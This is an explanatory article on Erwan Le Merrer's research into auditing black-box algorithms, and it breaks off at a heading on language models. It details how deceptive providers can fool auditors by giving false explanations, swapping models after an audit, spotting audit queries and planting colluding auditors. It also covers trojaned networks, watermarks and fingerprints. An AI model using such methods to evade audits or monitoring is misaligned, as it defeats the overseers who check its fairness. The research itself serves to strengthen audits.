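# Erwan Le Merrer on black-box auditing of algorithms and its limits

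## Erwan Le Merrer and the study of algorithms from outside

Erwan Le Merrer is a computer scientist in Rennes at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science. He works on auditing black boxes, which are algorithms that an outsider can query by sending an input and reading the output, but whose code, parameters and training data stay hidden. Most algorithms that make decisions about people are black boxes to those people. A bank's customer learns whether a loan was approved and a YouTube viewer sees suggested videos, but neither can inspect the program that made the choice. Researchers and regulators who want to check such a program often start with no more access than the customer has.

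Le Merrer calls his subject auditability, which he defines as "what can or cannot be audited/evaluated, and how". Much of his work, most of it with Gilles Trédan of the CNRS (the French national research centre) in Toulouse, is about how an audit can fail and what an auditor would need to know or assume for it to succeed.

### From networks to recommendations

He came to this from distributed systems, networks of computers that have no central machine in charge. His publication list on the bibliography site dblp starts in 2006 with papers on estimating the number of computers in a peer-to-peer network when none of them has a list of the members. It then lists ten years of work on storage, backup and file sharing, along with a 2016 thesis at the University of Rennes 1 on how to structure such networks.

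One result from that period shows a way of thinking that he later brought to audits. A centrality is a score for how important a node is to a network. The usual one, betweenness, is the share of shortest paths that run through the node. Computing it requires a map of the whole network, which no single computer in a peer-to-peer system has. In *Centralité du second ordre*, an Inria report that became a journal article in 2011, Kermarrec, Le Merrer and colleagues (2009) proposed a score that each node can compute for itself. A single message hops endlessly from neighbour to neighbour at random. Each node records the number of hops between successive visits and, after three such return times, starts to compute their standard deviation, which is lower for more important nodes.

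Two tight clusters of five nodes each, joined by a thin path, show why. While the message is in the left cluster, every node there gets frequent visits. Once it crosses over, the left cluster gets none for a long time. Ordinary nodes therefore have very uneven return times. The nodes where the path meets the clusters have steadier ones, because the message must pass through them whenever it crosses. A plain random walk would distort the score by visiting nodes with many neighbours more often. So a message at a node with *d* neighbours, having picked a next node with *d′* neighbours, moves there with probability *d/d′* (or always, if that ratio is above one) and otherwise stays put. Over time every node then gets the same number of visits, and only their regularity differs. The measure is still in use, and NetworkX, a popular Python library for graphs, has a function called *second order centrality*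 that computes it exactly without a wandering message.

Each node here learns something about the whole network from what passes through it. An auditor has a similar problem, but computers in a peer-to-peer network follow the agreed procedure, while a company under audit may not.

By 2016 Le Merrer and Trédan were applying these tools to commercial services, first to sites that rank people by influence, where they tried to work out which centrality measures the operators used. Their work the next year, while Le Merrer was at the technology company Technicolor, connects more clearly to auditing. In *The topological face of recommendation*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2017) proposed treating a recommender's output as a graph. Every video is a node, and an arrow runs from one video to another if the first one's page recommends the second. Anyone can collect a piece of this graph by starting at one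 video and following all the links to a fixed depth.

They did so on YouTube, following recommendations four steps deep from a popular Lady Gaga video. Each page had 19 recommendations, so a crawl that never met the same video twice would have gathered 137,561 videos. A crawler posing as a new user found 14,121. Another, sent within seconds of the first but with a returning user's cookie, found only 8,786, about 38% fewer. The returning user's graph had three large clusters and ten videos with more than 100 incoming links, while the new user's had seven large clusters and three such videos. Le Merrer and Trédan read this as a sign of how much YouTube knew about the viewer: it kept recommending the same few things to a familiar user and tried sport and news on a new one. Their interpretation rests on two crawls, but the difference between the graphs does show that the shape of the output carries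 information about the hidden system.

They next asked whether the shape could also reveal bias. They relied on two effects they expected bias to have, rather than on a definition of it. An ordinary recommender links items that resemble each other, so its graph consists of local links. A recommendation added for some other reason, such as profit, will often point to a distant item, and it must change how people move through the catalogue, since the company would otherwise have no reason to add it. The resulting graph is close to the "small-world" model that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published in 1998, in which a few long-range links in a mostly local network drastically shorten the paths between nodes.

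To test the idea, they built an artificial catalogue of 8,753 items. Each item got five random numbers as its visible features and five more as hidden ones, standing for things like profitability or political support. An "official" recommender linked each item to the 17 items nearest to it in visible features, and a second, biased recommender added the two nearest in hidden features. They varied how many of the hidden numbers copied the visible ones. The two recommenders are unrelated when none are copied, and they agree when all five are, which leaves no bias to find. The detector used a version of betweenness for links. It counted how many shortest paths run over each link, sorted the links by that count, and flagged the ones at the top as suspect. It picked out the biased links easily when the two sets of features were independent, and still did well when they shared one or two.

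For YouTube, they needed recommendations whose status they already knew, so they used the ones the site marked "Recommended for you", about 20% of those on each page. Over three crawls about a month apart, the links at the top of the ranking all had this mark. A stretch of wrong guesses followed, and then the method slowly improved again. By the 12.5% point on their curve, it had found close to half of the 4,491 marked links, while random guessing would have found an eighth.

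That is a decent result for such a simple method, but the personalisation it detected was openly labelled by YouTube. A secret commercial push would have no label to check the result against. The method also can't distinguish a paid placement from an honest attempt to offer the viewer some variety, since both create long links. Le Merrer and Trédan replied that variety is arguably a bias too, relative to the user's habits, which stretches the meaning of the word. They also argued that a viewer would hardly count a push towards nearby items as bias. This seems wrong for a shop, because competitors have grounds to complain if it always lists its own batteries ahead of theirs, even though it is only pushing customers towards a nearby item.

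Another assumption in the experiment is that YouTube served the crawler the same pages it would have served a person. Most of Le Merrer's later work starts from doubts about assumptions like this.

### A lender as a black box

A lender's loan decisions are a simpler example than YouTube. The lender runs a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into classes. Each input is a loan application with income, debts, age and so on, and the classes are "yes" and "no". Le Merrer (2024), in the winter-school lecture *Algorithmic audits of AIs*, used a similar example, a program that takes a person's census data and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year.

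The lender is the provider, the company that runs the audited algorithm. The auditor is whoever tests the algorithm from outside, whether a regulator, a researcher or a group of customers. A query is one application and its answer, and the audit set is the applications the auditor chooses to send.

The decision boundary is the set of points, among all possible applications, where the answer changes from no to yes, and an outsider can find parts of it. If the lender refuses an applicant who earns €20,000 and accepts an otherwise identical one who earns €40,000, the auditor can try €30,000, then the middle of whichever half still contains the change, and so on. As long as the answer changes only once in that range, ten queries locate the threshold to within about €20. With dozens of features instead of one, the boundary is a complicated surface, and the auditor will find only a few points on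 it.

Often the auditor cares less about the exact boundary than about who ends up on which side of it. The commonest measure is the demographic parity gap, the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. If *A(x)* = 1 means that the lender approves application *x*, and *s* marks the applicant's group, the gap is

P(*A(x)* = 1 | *s* = 1) − P(*A(x)* = 1 | *s* = 0).

A lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor who sends 200 applications from each group and counts 120 approvals against 90 would report that gap, but with samples this small, chance alone can shift the figure by about ten points either way. With 2,000 from each group, the margin shrinks to about three. The auditor also can't tell from the gap alone what caused it. If the men in the sample earn more, a rule based only on income will produce a gap.

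Even this simple calculation relies on assumptions that may not hold. In his lecture, Le Merrer said that research on fairness audits usually assumes that the auditor knows how real inputs are distributed and what type of model the provider uses, that neither group is extremely small, and that the model stays the same from one query to the next. The first assumption is easy to overlook. If the auditor invents applications that look nothing like those of the lender's real customers, the audit does not measure how fairly the lender treats those customers.

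All of this assumes that the answers are genuine. The lender's own developers can safely assume so because they have the model itself. They can inspect it, trace a refusal back to the features that caused it and run it on any input they like. An outsider can only ask questions and see the answers. In *Antagonistic audits of AIs*, a talk from late 2025, Le Merrer compared the outsider's position to the test in the film *Blade Runner*, where an examiner has to decide from a conversation whether someone is an android. He argued that if the remote system is truthful, the outsider's job amounts to the developer's job of explaining a model. Otherwise, the auditor has to determine whether the answers are genuine before using them to explain the model.

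Le Merrer distrusts providers mostly because of their commercial incentives. YouTube tunes its recommender to increase the time people spend watching, and Facebook tunes its advertising system to predict clicks. A change that satisfies an auditor may reduce viewing time or make the predictions less accurate. Le Merrer often cites the airline booking systems of the early 1980s, which listed flights on travel agents' screens. In 1983 the president of American Airlines, Robert Crandall, asked Congress why anyone would build such an expensive algorithm without being allowed to bias it in their own favour. American regulators banned the practice the next year. Few executives would defend such bias so openly now, which is why what Le Merrer and Trédan named the bouncer problem is of interest. In this problem, a provider refuses someone for a forbidden reason but states a respectable one, as a nightclub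 doorman might.

### The group in Rennes

Le Merrer moved into auditing partly while he was in a team with another purpose. When the bouncer paper appeared in 2020, the Rennes computer science laboratory IRISA presented him as an Inria researcher in WIDE, a team that designs large-scale distributed computer systems, according to IRISA's *WIDE*. The following year Inria selected AUDITA, a joint project on auditing recommendation algorithms that he ran with Anne-Marie Kermarrec of EPFL in Lausanne, his co-author on the peer-to-peer papers of 2006. He now belongs to ARTISHAU, a team that dates from 2024 and works on the security, traceability and audit of artificial intelligence, according to RNSR's *ARTISHAU Intelligence artificielle* (2024), an entry in France's register of research units. The team's contact is Teddy Furon, with whom Le Merrer has published since 2020.

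The doctoral students work on different problems, judging by their papers in dblp. Thibault Maho, working with Furon and Le Merrer, developed a fast way to find small changes to an image that flip a classifier's answer, using only queries. He then worked on fingerprints, which are sets of queries and answers that identify a model. Jade Garcia Bourrée has studied fairness audits, including how useful an official data interface is when the provider may manipulate it, how several auditors can share their work, and how to audit without exposing private data. Gurvan Richardeau studies large language models, including how to tell them apart with a game of twenty questions. Timothée Chauvin looks for cheap ways to detect that a company has changed the model behind its interface.

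Augustin Godinot defended his thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, in Rennes on 10 February 2026. The thesis is about auditing algorithms when their providers are deceptive. Godinot asks what is the least an auditor must assume in addition to having query access. He treats this as a problem of building prior knowledge and proposes a method that uses labelled data the auditor already has. He then examines whether it helps to ask the provider what type of model it runs, and ends with a fingerprint meant to detect a provider that swaps its model after passing the audit.

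Some of this work is close to government. *Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Tredan and Taïani, 2024) lists Godinot's affiliations as the University of Rennes, Inria, IRISA and PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Inria (2022) advertised a doctoral position with PEReN and described the research as a "cat-and-mouse game" between auditor and platform. The researcher would find the best way to measure a remote model, then design the platform's countermeasures, and use the contest to prove what is impossible. The results were meant to guide regulators as well as scientists. Le Merrer also has a four-year project, PACMAM, on passive and active monitoring of models, funded by France's national research agency, and a chair in sequoIA, the AI cluster in Rennes. Another of his projects is ERX, an AI-driven vending machine built to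 make people wonder how free their choices are.

His role in Regalia, Inria's project on auditing the algorithms of large platforms, seems less formal from the available record. Benoit Rottembourg described the project in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2022 and cited a paper on audits and the law by Le Merrer, Ronan Pons and Trédan, but did not list the project's members. dblp lists three papers that Le Merrer and Rottembourg co-wrote between 2023 and 2025, all on fairness audits.

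Rottembourg set four requirements for the queries in a black-box test of a platform. They must be statistically representative of what the algorithm does, cover enough of its possible behaviour to reveal any significant harm, and be few enough not to disrupt the service. They must also be hard for the platform to recognise as a test, because a platform that recognises a test can change its answers.

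## Why a dishonest provider can pass an audit

A provider doesn't need to recognise a test if it only has to explain one decision. Facebook puts a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button on its ads and Google has a similar feature, as AlgorithmWatch's *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services* noted. A bank could explain a refused loan in the same way. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) concluded that such an explanation can't show a customer that the decision was fair, because she has no evidence beyond what the provider tells her.

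They set strict rules for the provider. It has to explain every decision, and each explanation has to be a rule from which the decision follows. If a club tells a guest that it doesn't admit people in disguise, that rule must keep out everyone in disguise. Such an explanation would settle the matter if the guest could check it, since a rule that never mentions age can't be using age. The argument that she can't check it has four premises:

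1. The customer has no independent reason to trust the provider.
2. She sees one decision and one explanation.
3. She can check only that the explanation fits her own case and agrees with the decision.
4. Whatever the decision, some innocent classifier, meaning one that ignores all forbidden features, would have made the same decision about her.

A provider that used a user's age can give her an explanation from a classifier that ignores age. An honest provider could have given her the same explanation, so she can't tell from it whether the provider used her age.

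The fourth premise has a short proof, although it sounds the most doubtful. Every classifier that uses only permitted features has an opposite, which uses the same features and accepts exactly the applicants the first refuses. For any one applicant, exactly one of the two matches the provider's decision, so half of all these innocent classifiers do. Many of the matching classifiers are absurd, such as a rule that refuses this applicant and nobody else. But Le Merrer and Trédan also showed that believable ones exist for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions.

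The premise about trust holds even if most providers are honest, as long as the customer can't tell which ones are lying. An honest lender's explanation still helps her by telling her what to change before she applies again. A false explanation carries some risk for the lender if a court later compares it with the lender's records. In both cases, though, any assurance that the explanation is true comes from something other than the explanation itself.

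### Two guests who differ only in age

The second premise is easier to attack, because customers can talk to each other. Suppose the club secretly refuses people in disguise who are 60 or older. Two guests arrive in the same disguise and the same white socks, one aged 49 and the other 62. The club admits the younger one, saying it allows disguises, and refuses the older one, saying it doesn't. Each explanation is fine on its own, but the guests can expose the lie if they compare explanations, because a rule that ignores age must give the same answer to two people who differ only in age.

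Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they differ only in forbidden features and get different decisions. Every classifier that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, because if changing the forbidden features never changed a decision, the classifier would be ignoring them. Finding a pair proves that the provider used a forbidden feature, as long as its model is not random and did not change between the two queries. The tester can rule out the use of forbidden features only by trying every possible input and finding no pair.

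The test uses only the decisions, not the explanations. Anti-discrimination groups have long sent matched people to the same venue or landlord for this reason.

To see how hard it is to find an incoherent pair, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each as a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on it, with an average accuracy of about 77%, and treated employment, age, foreigner status and sex/status (a single feature in this data) as forbidden. For each network, they took 50 customers from outside its training data and gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn, which made 2,450 pairs. An average of 4.25% of the pairs were incoherent when all four features were swapped at once, but only 0.27% were when sex/status alone was swapped.

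If a share *p* of pairs is incoherent, the chance that *n* random pairs all look fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to find an incoherent pair with probability *c* therefore needs

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

At 99% confidence, this gives 107 pairs for all four features and 1,704 for sex/status. Le Merrer and Trédan reported 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, in both the journal and the preprint, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%. At 99%, the test needs about a third fewer pairs than they reported.

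They concluded from these numbers that a lone user can hardly detect the lie. That seems right for someone who applies for one loan, but 107 pairs is not many for a regulator. The experiment may also make the task look harder than it is, since swapping the sex/status values of two customers changes nothing when the values are the same. When the researchers put a random value into one forbidden feature, 8.09% of the decisions changed, and at that rate 55 pairs would be enough. But such profiles look artificial, so a provider might notice them. It could also limit the number of queries or block the tester.

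The number of pairs a tester needs also depends on how much discrimination there is to find. The preprint of *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) gives a formula that connects the two. For the lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women, 15% of pairs are incoherent if the whole gap comes from the direct use of sex and every woman it approves would also have been approved as a man. A tester would then need only 29 pairs.

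Two other limits seem more serious than the number of queries. First, the tester has to know which features the provider uses. Researchers who studied Facebook's advertising system counted up to 893 features for a user. If two testers differ in a feature that neither knows about, the provider can say that this feature explains the different decisions. Second, a permitted feature may be a proxy for a forbidden one. A lender that ignores ethnicity but relies on postcodes may treat ethnic groups very differently without having a single incoherent pair. Le Merrer and Trédan mention such proxies but leave them aside.

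They suggested that users could pool their observations, citing researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing with 43 accounts. The Uber study worked because the researchers controlled the accounts. Real bank customers rarely match on every permitted feature, so the pool would have to be very large or contain invented applicants, and its members would have to share private data.

### Binding the provider to one model

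Their other proposed remedy was cryptography. Protocols already let a storage company prove that it still held a customer's files, and Le Merrer and Trédan hoped for something similar for explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues built such a system in *ExpProof* (2025).

Before answering any customers, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the numbers inside its model without revealing them. Each customer then receives a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets her check that the explanation came from the committed model by an agreed method without seeing the model's numbers. The method is a version of LIME, which runs the model on many invented points near the customer's application and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The features with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation. The bank and the customer both contribute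 to the random choice of points, so the bank can't pick ones that make it look good. In tests on three standard datasets with small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

This defeats the bouncer's trick, because the bank can no longer explain one model while using another. But the proof doesn't show that the committed model is fair. LIME is an approximation and reports only the features with the most weight, so a correctly computed explanation can omit a feature with less influence. A model that discriminates through proxies can also pass. The bank also has to agree to run the system, and it may have little reason to unless a regulator insists.

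### Changing the model after the audit

A regulator will usually skip the explanations and measure the decisions. The danger then is fairwashing, or making an unfair system look fair to an auditor without making it fair for users. For example, a provider can show the auditor a fair model and replace it afterwards.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues studied this case with a framework that Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022. The provider first declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor then sends her queries and records the answers. The provider may then switch to any other model of the declared type that gives the same answers on the audit set, since the auditor could repeat those queries. She wants to know how far the demographic parity gap could move after such a switch.

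If the declared type of model can fit any pattern of answers at all, the possible gaps span a range of

2 − (share of group 1 that she audited + share of group 0 that she audited).

If an auditor queries 50 people in each of two groups of 500, the provider is tied to its answers for those 100 people but can answer as it likes for the other 900. Each group's approval rate can therefore vary by 0.9, depending on the 450 people the auditor did not ask about, and the gap between the two rates can vary by 1.8. The widest possible range for the gap is 2, from −1 to 1, so the audit has ruled out very little. To reduce the range to 0.2, the auditor would have to query 90% of both groups.

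The formula contains only the number of people audited in each group, not who they are, so no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the type of model, because she can't rule out any pattern of answers.

A random sample still gives a good estimate of the gap in the model that answered the audit. But the auditor has no guarantee about the model that users meet later, unless she can detect the change. The range is also a worst case, and few lenders would want to refuse every woman who was not in the audit set.

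Real models can't fit every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (many small trees whose outputs are added together) with 500 settings in total. The data were 395 students' exam results, 6,172 criminal defendants' records and 22,268 people's incomes. For each setting, they checked how well the model could match random labels. This measured its capacity, which is how freely a type of model can fit any pattern of answers. They then audited a random tenth of each dataset and computed how much the gap could still change.

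It could move further as model capacity rose on all three datasets. For the student and income data, the models with the most capacity came close to the theoretical maximum. But on the two larger datasets, the most accurate models had fairly low capacity, and an ordinary random audit constrained them well. A provider that only wants good predictions would therefore tend to choose a model that is easy to audit.

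This is more encouraging than the theorem, but it gives little protection against a provider that wants to cheat. In almost every case, the settings that were hardest to audit were within one percentage point of the best accuracy. Godinot and colleagues concluded that regulators need either more than query access or certificates from the provider. Their evidence comes from fairly small models of tabular data, so the conclusion rests mainly on the theory for the much larger models in commercial use.

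### What the auditor knows in advance

A provider that recognises the auditor's queries can alter its answers to her during the audit while giving everyone else the real ones. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) asked when the auditor could detect this. They assumed the worst case for her, in which the provider receives all her queries at once and knows that they are an audit.

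The auditor then needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. The paper calls this the auditor's prior and defines it as the set of models she could reasonably expect an honest provider to run. She checks whether the answers are fair and whether they could have come from a model in that set. If the set is public, the second check is useless. At least one model in the set must be fair, since otherwise she could have failed the provider without an audit. A provider that knows the set can therefore give that model's answers and pass both checks. A regulator who tests companies against a well-known public dataset has this problem.

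The proposed solution is a private dataset of cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. For the lender, these might be past borrowers who did or did not repay. Even an honest provider's model will make some mistakes on these cases, so the auditor sets a tolerance. A dishonest provider will change as few answers as it can to close the gap, but it doesn't know the auditor's correct answers, so its changes may push the number of mistakes above the tolerance.

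The chance of detecting a dishonest provider depends on the number of queries and on how large the gap between men and women in the true answers is compared with the tolerance. If men and women in the auditor's dataset repaid equally often, the chance is zero, because removing the gap from an unfair model's answers brings them closer to the truth. If the true answers are very unequal, any set of answers without a gap must contain many mistakes, and detection becomes likely or even certain.

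A lender that had really corrected its model for all its customers could give the same answers as one that was faking, and would look just as suspicious. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that an honest provider's model always stays within the tolerance. In practice, an auditor who used this method on its own could accuse companies that had sacrificed some accuracy for fairness.

In the experiments, the researchers trained two models to predict from census data whether people in Minnesota had a job, and compared the predictions for white people with those for everyone else. They also trained a neural network to recognise attributes such as smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and compared its predictions for men and women. By altering the models' answers, a provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, nearly all of the models' unfairness.

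When the researchers raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the amount a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases shown, the smile detector. Smiles are easy to recognise, so every decent model gets nearly all of them right and the auditor can set a strict tolerance. Employment is much harder to predict from a few personal details, and honest models make enough mistakes that a dishonest model's errors don't stand out. Loan repayment is probably closer in difficulty to employment than to smiles.

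### Work from 2026

If a provider can cheat easily because it recognises the audit queries, the auditor could try to hide them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of why an auditor might do this. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used when they searched its ad library for scams, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

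In their protocol, the provider first answers a large set of candidate queries and commits to the results. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The protocol does not change the model, and it usually requires much less computation from the provider than earlier cryptographic schemes, which went further and proved fairness directly, for example by certifying that a decision tree was trained fairly.

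As a result, the provider can no longer change only the answers that count. In an ordinary audit with 400 queries split equally between two groups, it can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. In a test on credit-card customers, hiding half of the gap between men and women took 38 changed answers in an ordinary audit and 152 in a hidden one. The auditor also included 50 queries whose true answers she knew, and her chance of catching a changed answer rose from 20% to 36%. On a set of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, it rose from 1.5% to only 2.8%.

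These improvements depend on how cautious the provider is. The theorem behind them gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability, though fewer might work. In the credit-card test, the provider cautiously removed the whole gap. If it had removed only half the gap across all the candidates, it would have changed about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and passed roughly half the time.

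Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a provider can always widen the gap by changing its model after the audit. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions could be reversed to widen the gap, *B* the number of queries and *s* the size of the larger group. A provider with an unlimited choice of models can widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. Suppose the lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 60% and 45% of them. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 men it refused and refusing the 225 women it approved, so *N* is 425. After 100 queries it can still add (425 − 100)/500, or 65 points, to the gap of 15, even if the auditor spent every query on those 425 people. In the experiments, the gap could grow less with logistic regressions and neural networks, which can't produce every pattern of answers.

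Pooling, the remedy from the bouncer paper, can fail because some of the auditors may secretly work for the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals, employers and others who audit a language model together, each keeping its queries private and sharing only its counts. In a simple version where everyone reports once, two false auditors alongside 20 honest ones were enough to make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. When reports arrive over many rounds, even one false auditor can be enough.

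Throwing out unusual reports doesn't help, because that would also exclude honest hospitals with unusual patients. The researchers instead compare each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones and give less weight to counts that don't fit. This reduced the error by up to 78% on average. Even when 49% of the auditors were false, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, though models close to the threshold remained hard to judge. Because the method relies on changes over time, false figures that stay steady would be harder to catch. It also assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic and answers them truthfully.

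## Telling which model is behind an interface, and whether it has changed

An auditor's results are of little use once the provider has swapped its model, so she needs a way to detect the swap. A company that has spent heavily on training a model faces a similar problem if it suspects that a rival's service runs a stolen copy, because it too can only send queries and read the answers.

Le Merrer and his co-authors have worked on four versions of this problem. An owner wants to prove that a suspect service runs its model. A manufacturer wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the model inside a device it sold. An auditor wants to identify an unknown model, and a customer wants to notice when the model behind a familiar service changes. Randomly chosen inputs help little, because two good classifiers agree on most of them. The researchers therefore look for inputs on which models disagree.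 Many of these lie near the decision boundary, where a model's answer switches.

A thief can compress or retrain a stolen model, so the inputs used to prove ownership have to work despite small changes to the model, while those used to test for tampering have to reveal such changes.

### Marking a model to prove ownership

An owner puts a watermark into a model to recognise it later. The first watermarks for neural networks were stored in the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so checking for one required a copy of the network. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, proposed one that the owner can check by querying the model.

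The owner starts with images that the model classifies correctly and changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's error. Some of the altered images cross the decision boundary and get a wrong label, while others come close to it but keep the correct label. The owner keeps 50 of each as a secret key and trains the model a little further, until it labels all 100 correctly. This bends the boundary around the images that had crossed it, while the other 50 keep it from moving too far.

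To test a suspect service, the owner sends the 100 images and counts the mismatches with the recorded labels. An exact copy produces none, but a copy that the thief has altered may produce some, so the owner needs a threshold. Le Merrer and his co-authors assumed that an unrelated model would match each label with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. The number of mismatches *Z* then follows

P(*Z* = *z*) = C(100, *z*) / 2¹⁰⁰,

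where C(100, *z*) is the number of ways to choose *z* images out of 100. Under this assumption, an unrelated model has a 4.4% chance of fewer than 42 mismatches, and the owner claims the model if the count is below 42.

They tried this on three small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Embedding the key of 100 images lowered one network's accuracy by about 0.8% and another's hardly at all. They then tried to remove the mark, as a thief might, by deleting weights, compressing the networks and retraining them on new altered images. The mark survived most attacks that left a network accurate enough to be worth stealing. It failed most clearly on a recurrent network that still had 98.7% accuracy after losing half its weights but gave 60 mismatches with the key.

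The coin-toss assumption is the method's weak point, because the labels in the key are the correct ones, and any model that copes well with slightly altered images will match them, whoever built it. When the alterations were small, some unmarked networks fell below the threshold, and Le Merrer and colleagues eliminated these false alarms only by altering the images more strongly. Some developers train networks on altered images to make them more robust, and such a network might look stolen. The method also assumes that the thief copied the weights. If the thief instead trained a new network on the original's answers, the new network may not carry the mark.

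### Detecting tampering

To detect tampering, a model's owner wants inputs whose labels change as easily as possible. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) calls these inputs markers. Before releasing the model, the owner records its answers to a secret set of markers, then repeats the queries later. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one changed label proves that someone has altered the model. The number of markers needed is calculated with the same formula as the number of pairs in the search for incoherent pairs. For 99% confidence, the owner needs seven markers if tampering would change the labels of half of them, but 459 if it would change only 1%.

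Le Merrer and Trédan compared ordinary test images with three kinds of marker. The simplest were images of random black and white pixels. These look nothing like the training data, so training does little to hold the decision boundary in place around them. The second kind were test images whose labels changed when the researchers added small random numbers to the weights. The third were images altered just enough to cross the decision boundary. The researchers then altered the three digit-recognition networks by rounding their weights, deleting small weights, retraining on 300 new images or adding the 2017 watermark.

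Ordinary images changed label less than 2% of the time. Images just over the boundary changed most often on average, with a high of 86% for the watermark on the recurrent network. A separate test used a trojaned network, which an attacker had modified to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern. About 5% of ordinary images changed label, compared with 46% of the random-pixel ones. At those rates, ten random-pixel markers would have a 99.8% chance of detecting the trojan, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images.

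The researchers also tested one kind of marker on five large image classifiers, and it again outperformed ordinary images at detecting the deletion of small weights. The smallest deletions went undetected. In one network that classifies digits, a slight deletion left accuracy on 10,000 test images unchanged. This limit matters to a manufacturer whose device someone has broken into, but less to a fairness auditor, because a change that doesn't alter any decisions doesn't harm applicants.

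Both methods compute their boundary images from the model's weights, but an outsider can also get close to the boundary using only queries. *SurFree* (2020), which Maho developed with Furon and Le Merrer, works this way. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of query-only attacks, reported that *SurFree* found small label-flipping changes faster than two rivals, most clearly within the first 750 queries.

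### Recognising a model by its mistakes

Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint doesn't require the owner to alter the model. Early fingerprints used images crafted to lie near the model's decision boundary, which a provider might detect and reject. In *FBI* (2022), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer showed that ordinary photographs work better. They tested 35 public image classifiers and 1,046 variants, which they made by compressing or lightly retraining the originals or by distorting the input images.

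If the hidden model is one of those 1,081, the tester can identify it by elimination. She sends a photograph for which the remaining candidates give different outputs, rules out those whose output doesn't match the hidden model's, and repeats. This usually took five photographs or fewer.

An unfamiliar variant may disagree with every model on the list, so elimination fails. The tester then sends a larger set of photographs and records only whether each answer is right or wrong. She compares this record, *Z*, with the record *Y* of the model she suspects, using the distance

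*D* = 1 − *I*(*Y*; *Z*) / min(*H*(*Y*), *H*(*Z*)).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a record is, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one record reveals about the other. Suppose two models each classify 50 of 100 photographs correctly. *D* is 0 if they are right on the same 50, about 0.47 if they are both right or both wrong on 90 photographs, and 1 if that happens on only 50, as it would by chance.

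Photographs that every model gets right don't help tell models apart. Using 100 photographs on which known models disagreed most, the method recognised 95.2% of the hidden variants and wrongly matched 5% of unrelated models. IP-Guard, an earlier method that uses crafted images, recognised 66.9%, less than the 79.4% recognised with photographs picked at random.

A 5% error rate is still high for an accusation of theft, because an owner who tests 200 unrelated services would wrongly accuse about ten of them. Maho and colleagues insisted that no fingerprint, including theirs, formally guarantees what is inside the black box, and that owners who need a guarantee should use a watermark. They are right about fingerprints, but the 2017 watermark's guarantee depends on its coin-toss assumption.

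In *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues split every fingerprint into three parts: how it chooses the queries, how it represents the answers, and how it decides from two sets of answers whether one model is a copy of the other. They recombined the parts of four published methods into about 100 new fingerprints. Many were worse than the originals, but IP-Guard's detection rate rose by 10 percentage points when they built its crafted images from photographs that the model had misclassified.

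They also tried a very simple baseline. The owner collects inputs that her model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. They named it after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, on the idea that good models are right in the same way but wrong in different ways. A direct copy always repeats the mistake. If α and α′ are the accuracies of the two models and δ is the share of all inputs on which they disagree, an unrelated model gives a different answer to one of these inputs with a probability of at least

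(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

For two models that are both 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs, this is 50%. A random input would tell them apart only 15% of the time.

On the two standard benchmarks, this baseline was about as good as the best published methods, mostly because the benchmarks were easy. With 100 queries and a 5% false alarm rate, the baseline and three of the four published methods detected every model that the thief had copied outright, retrained or stored with rounded weights. The methods differed much more when the thief had trained a new model on the original's labels. IP-Guard detected 12% of these copies, the baseline 46% and the best method 59%.

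High detection rates in earlier papers therefore mean little unless the tests included thieves of this second type. The 95.2% rate from 2022 has this problem because all the variants were light alterations of known models, and Maho and colleagues had assumed that the thief lacked the resources for much retraining. Their finding that ordinary photographs outperform crafted images has held up better, since Godinot and colleagues found the same on other benchmarks.

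### Language models and their settings

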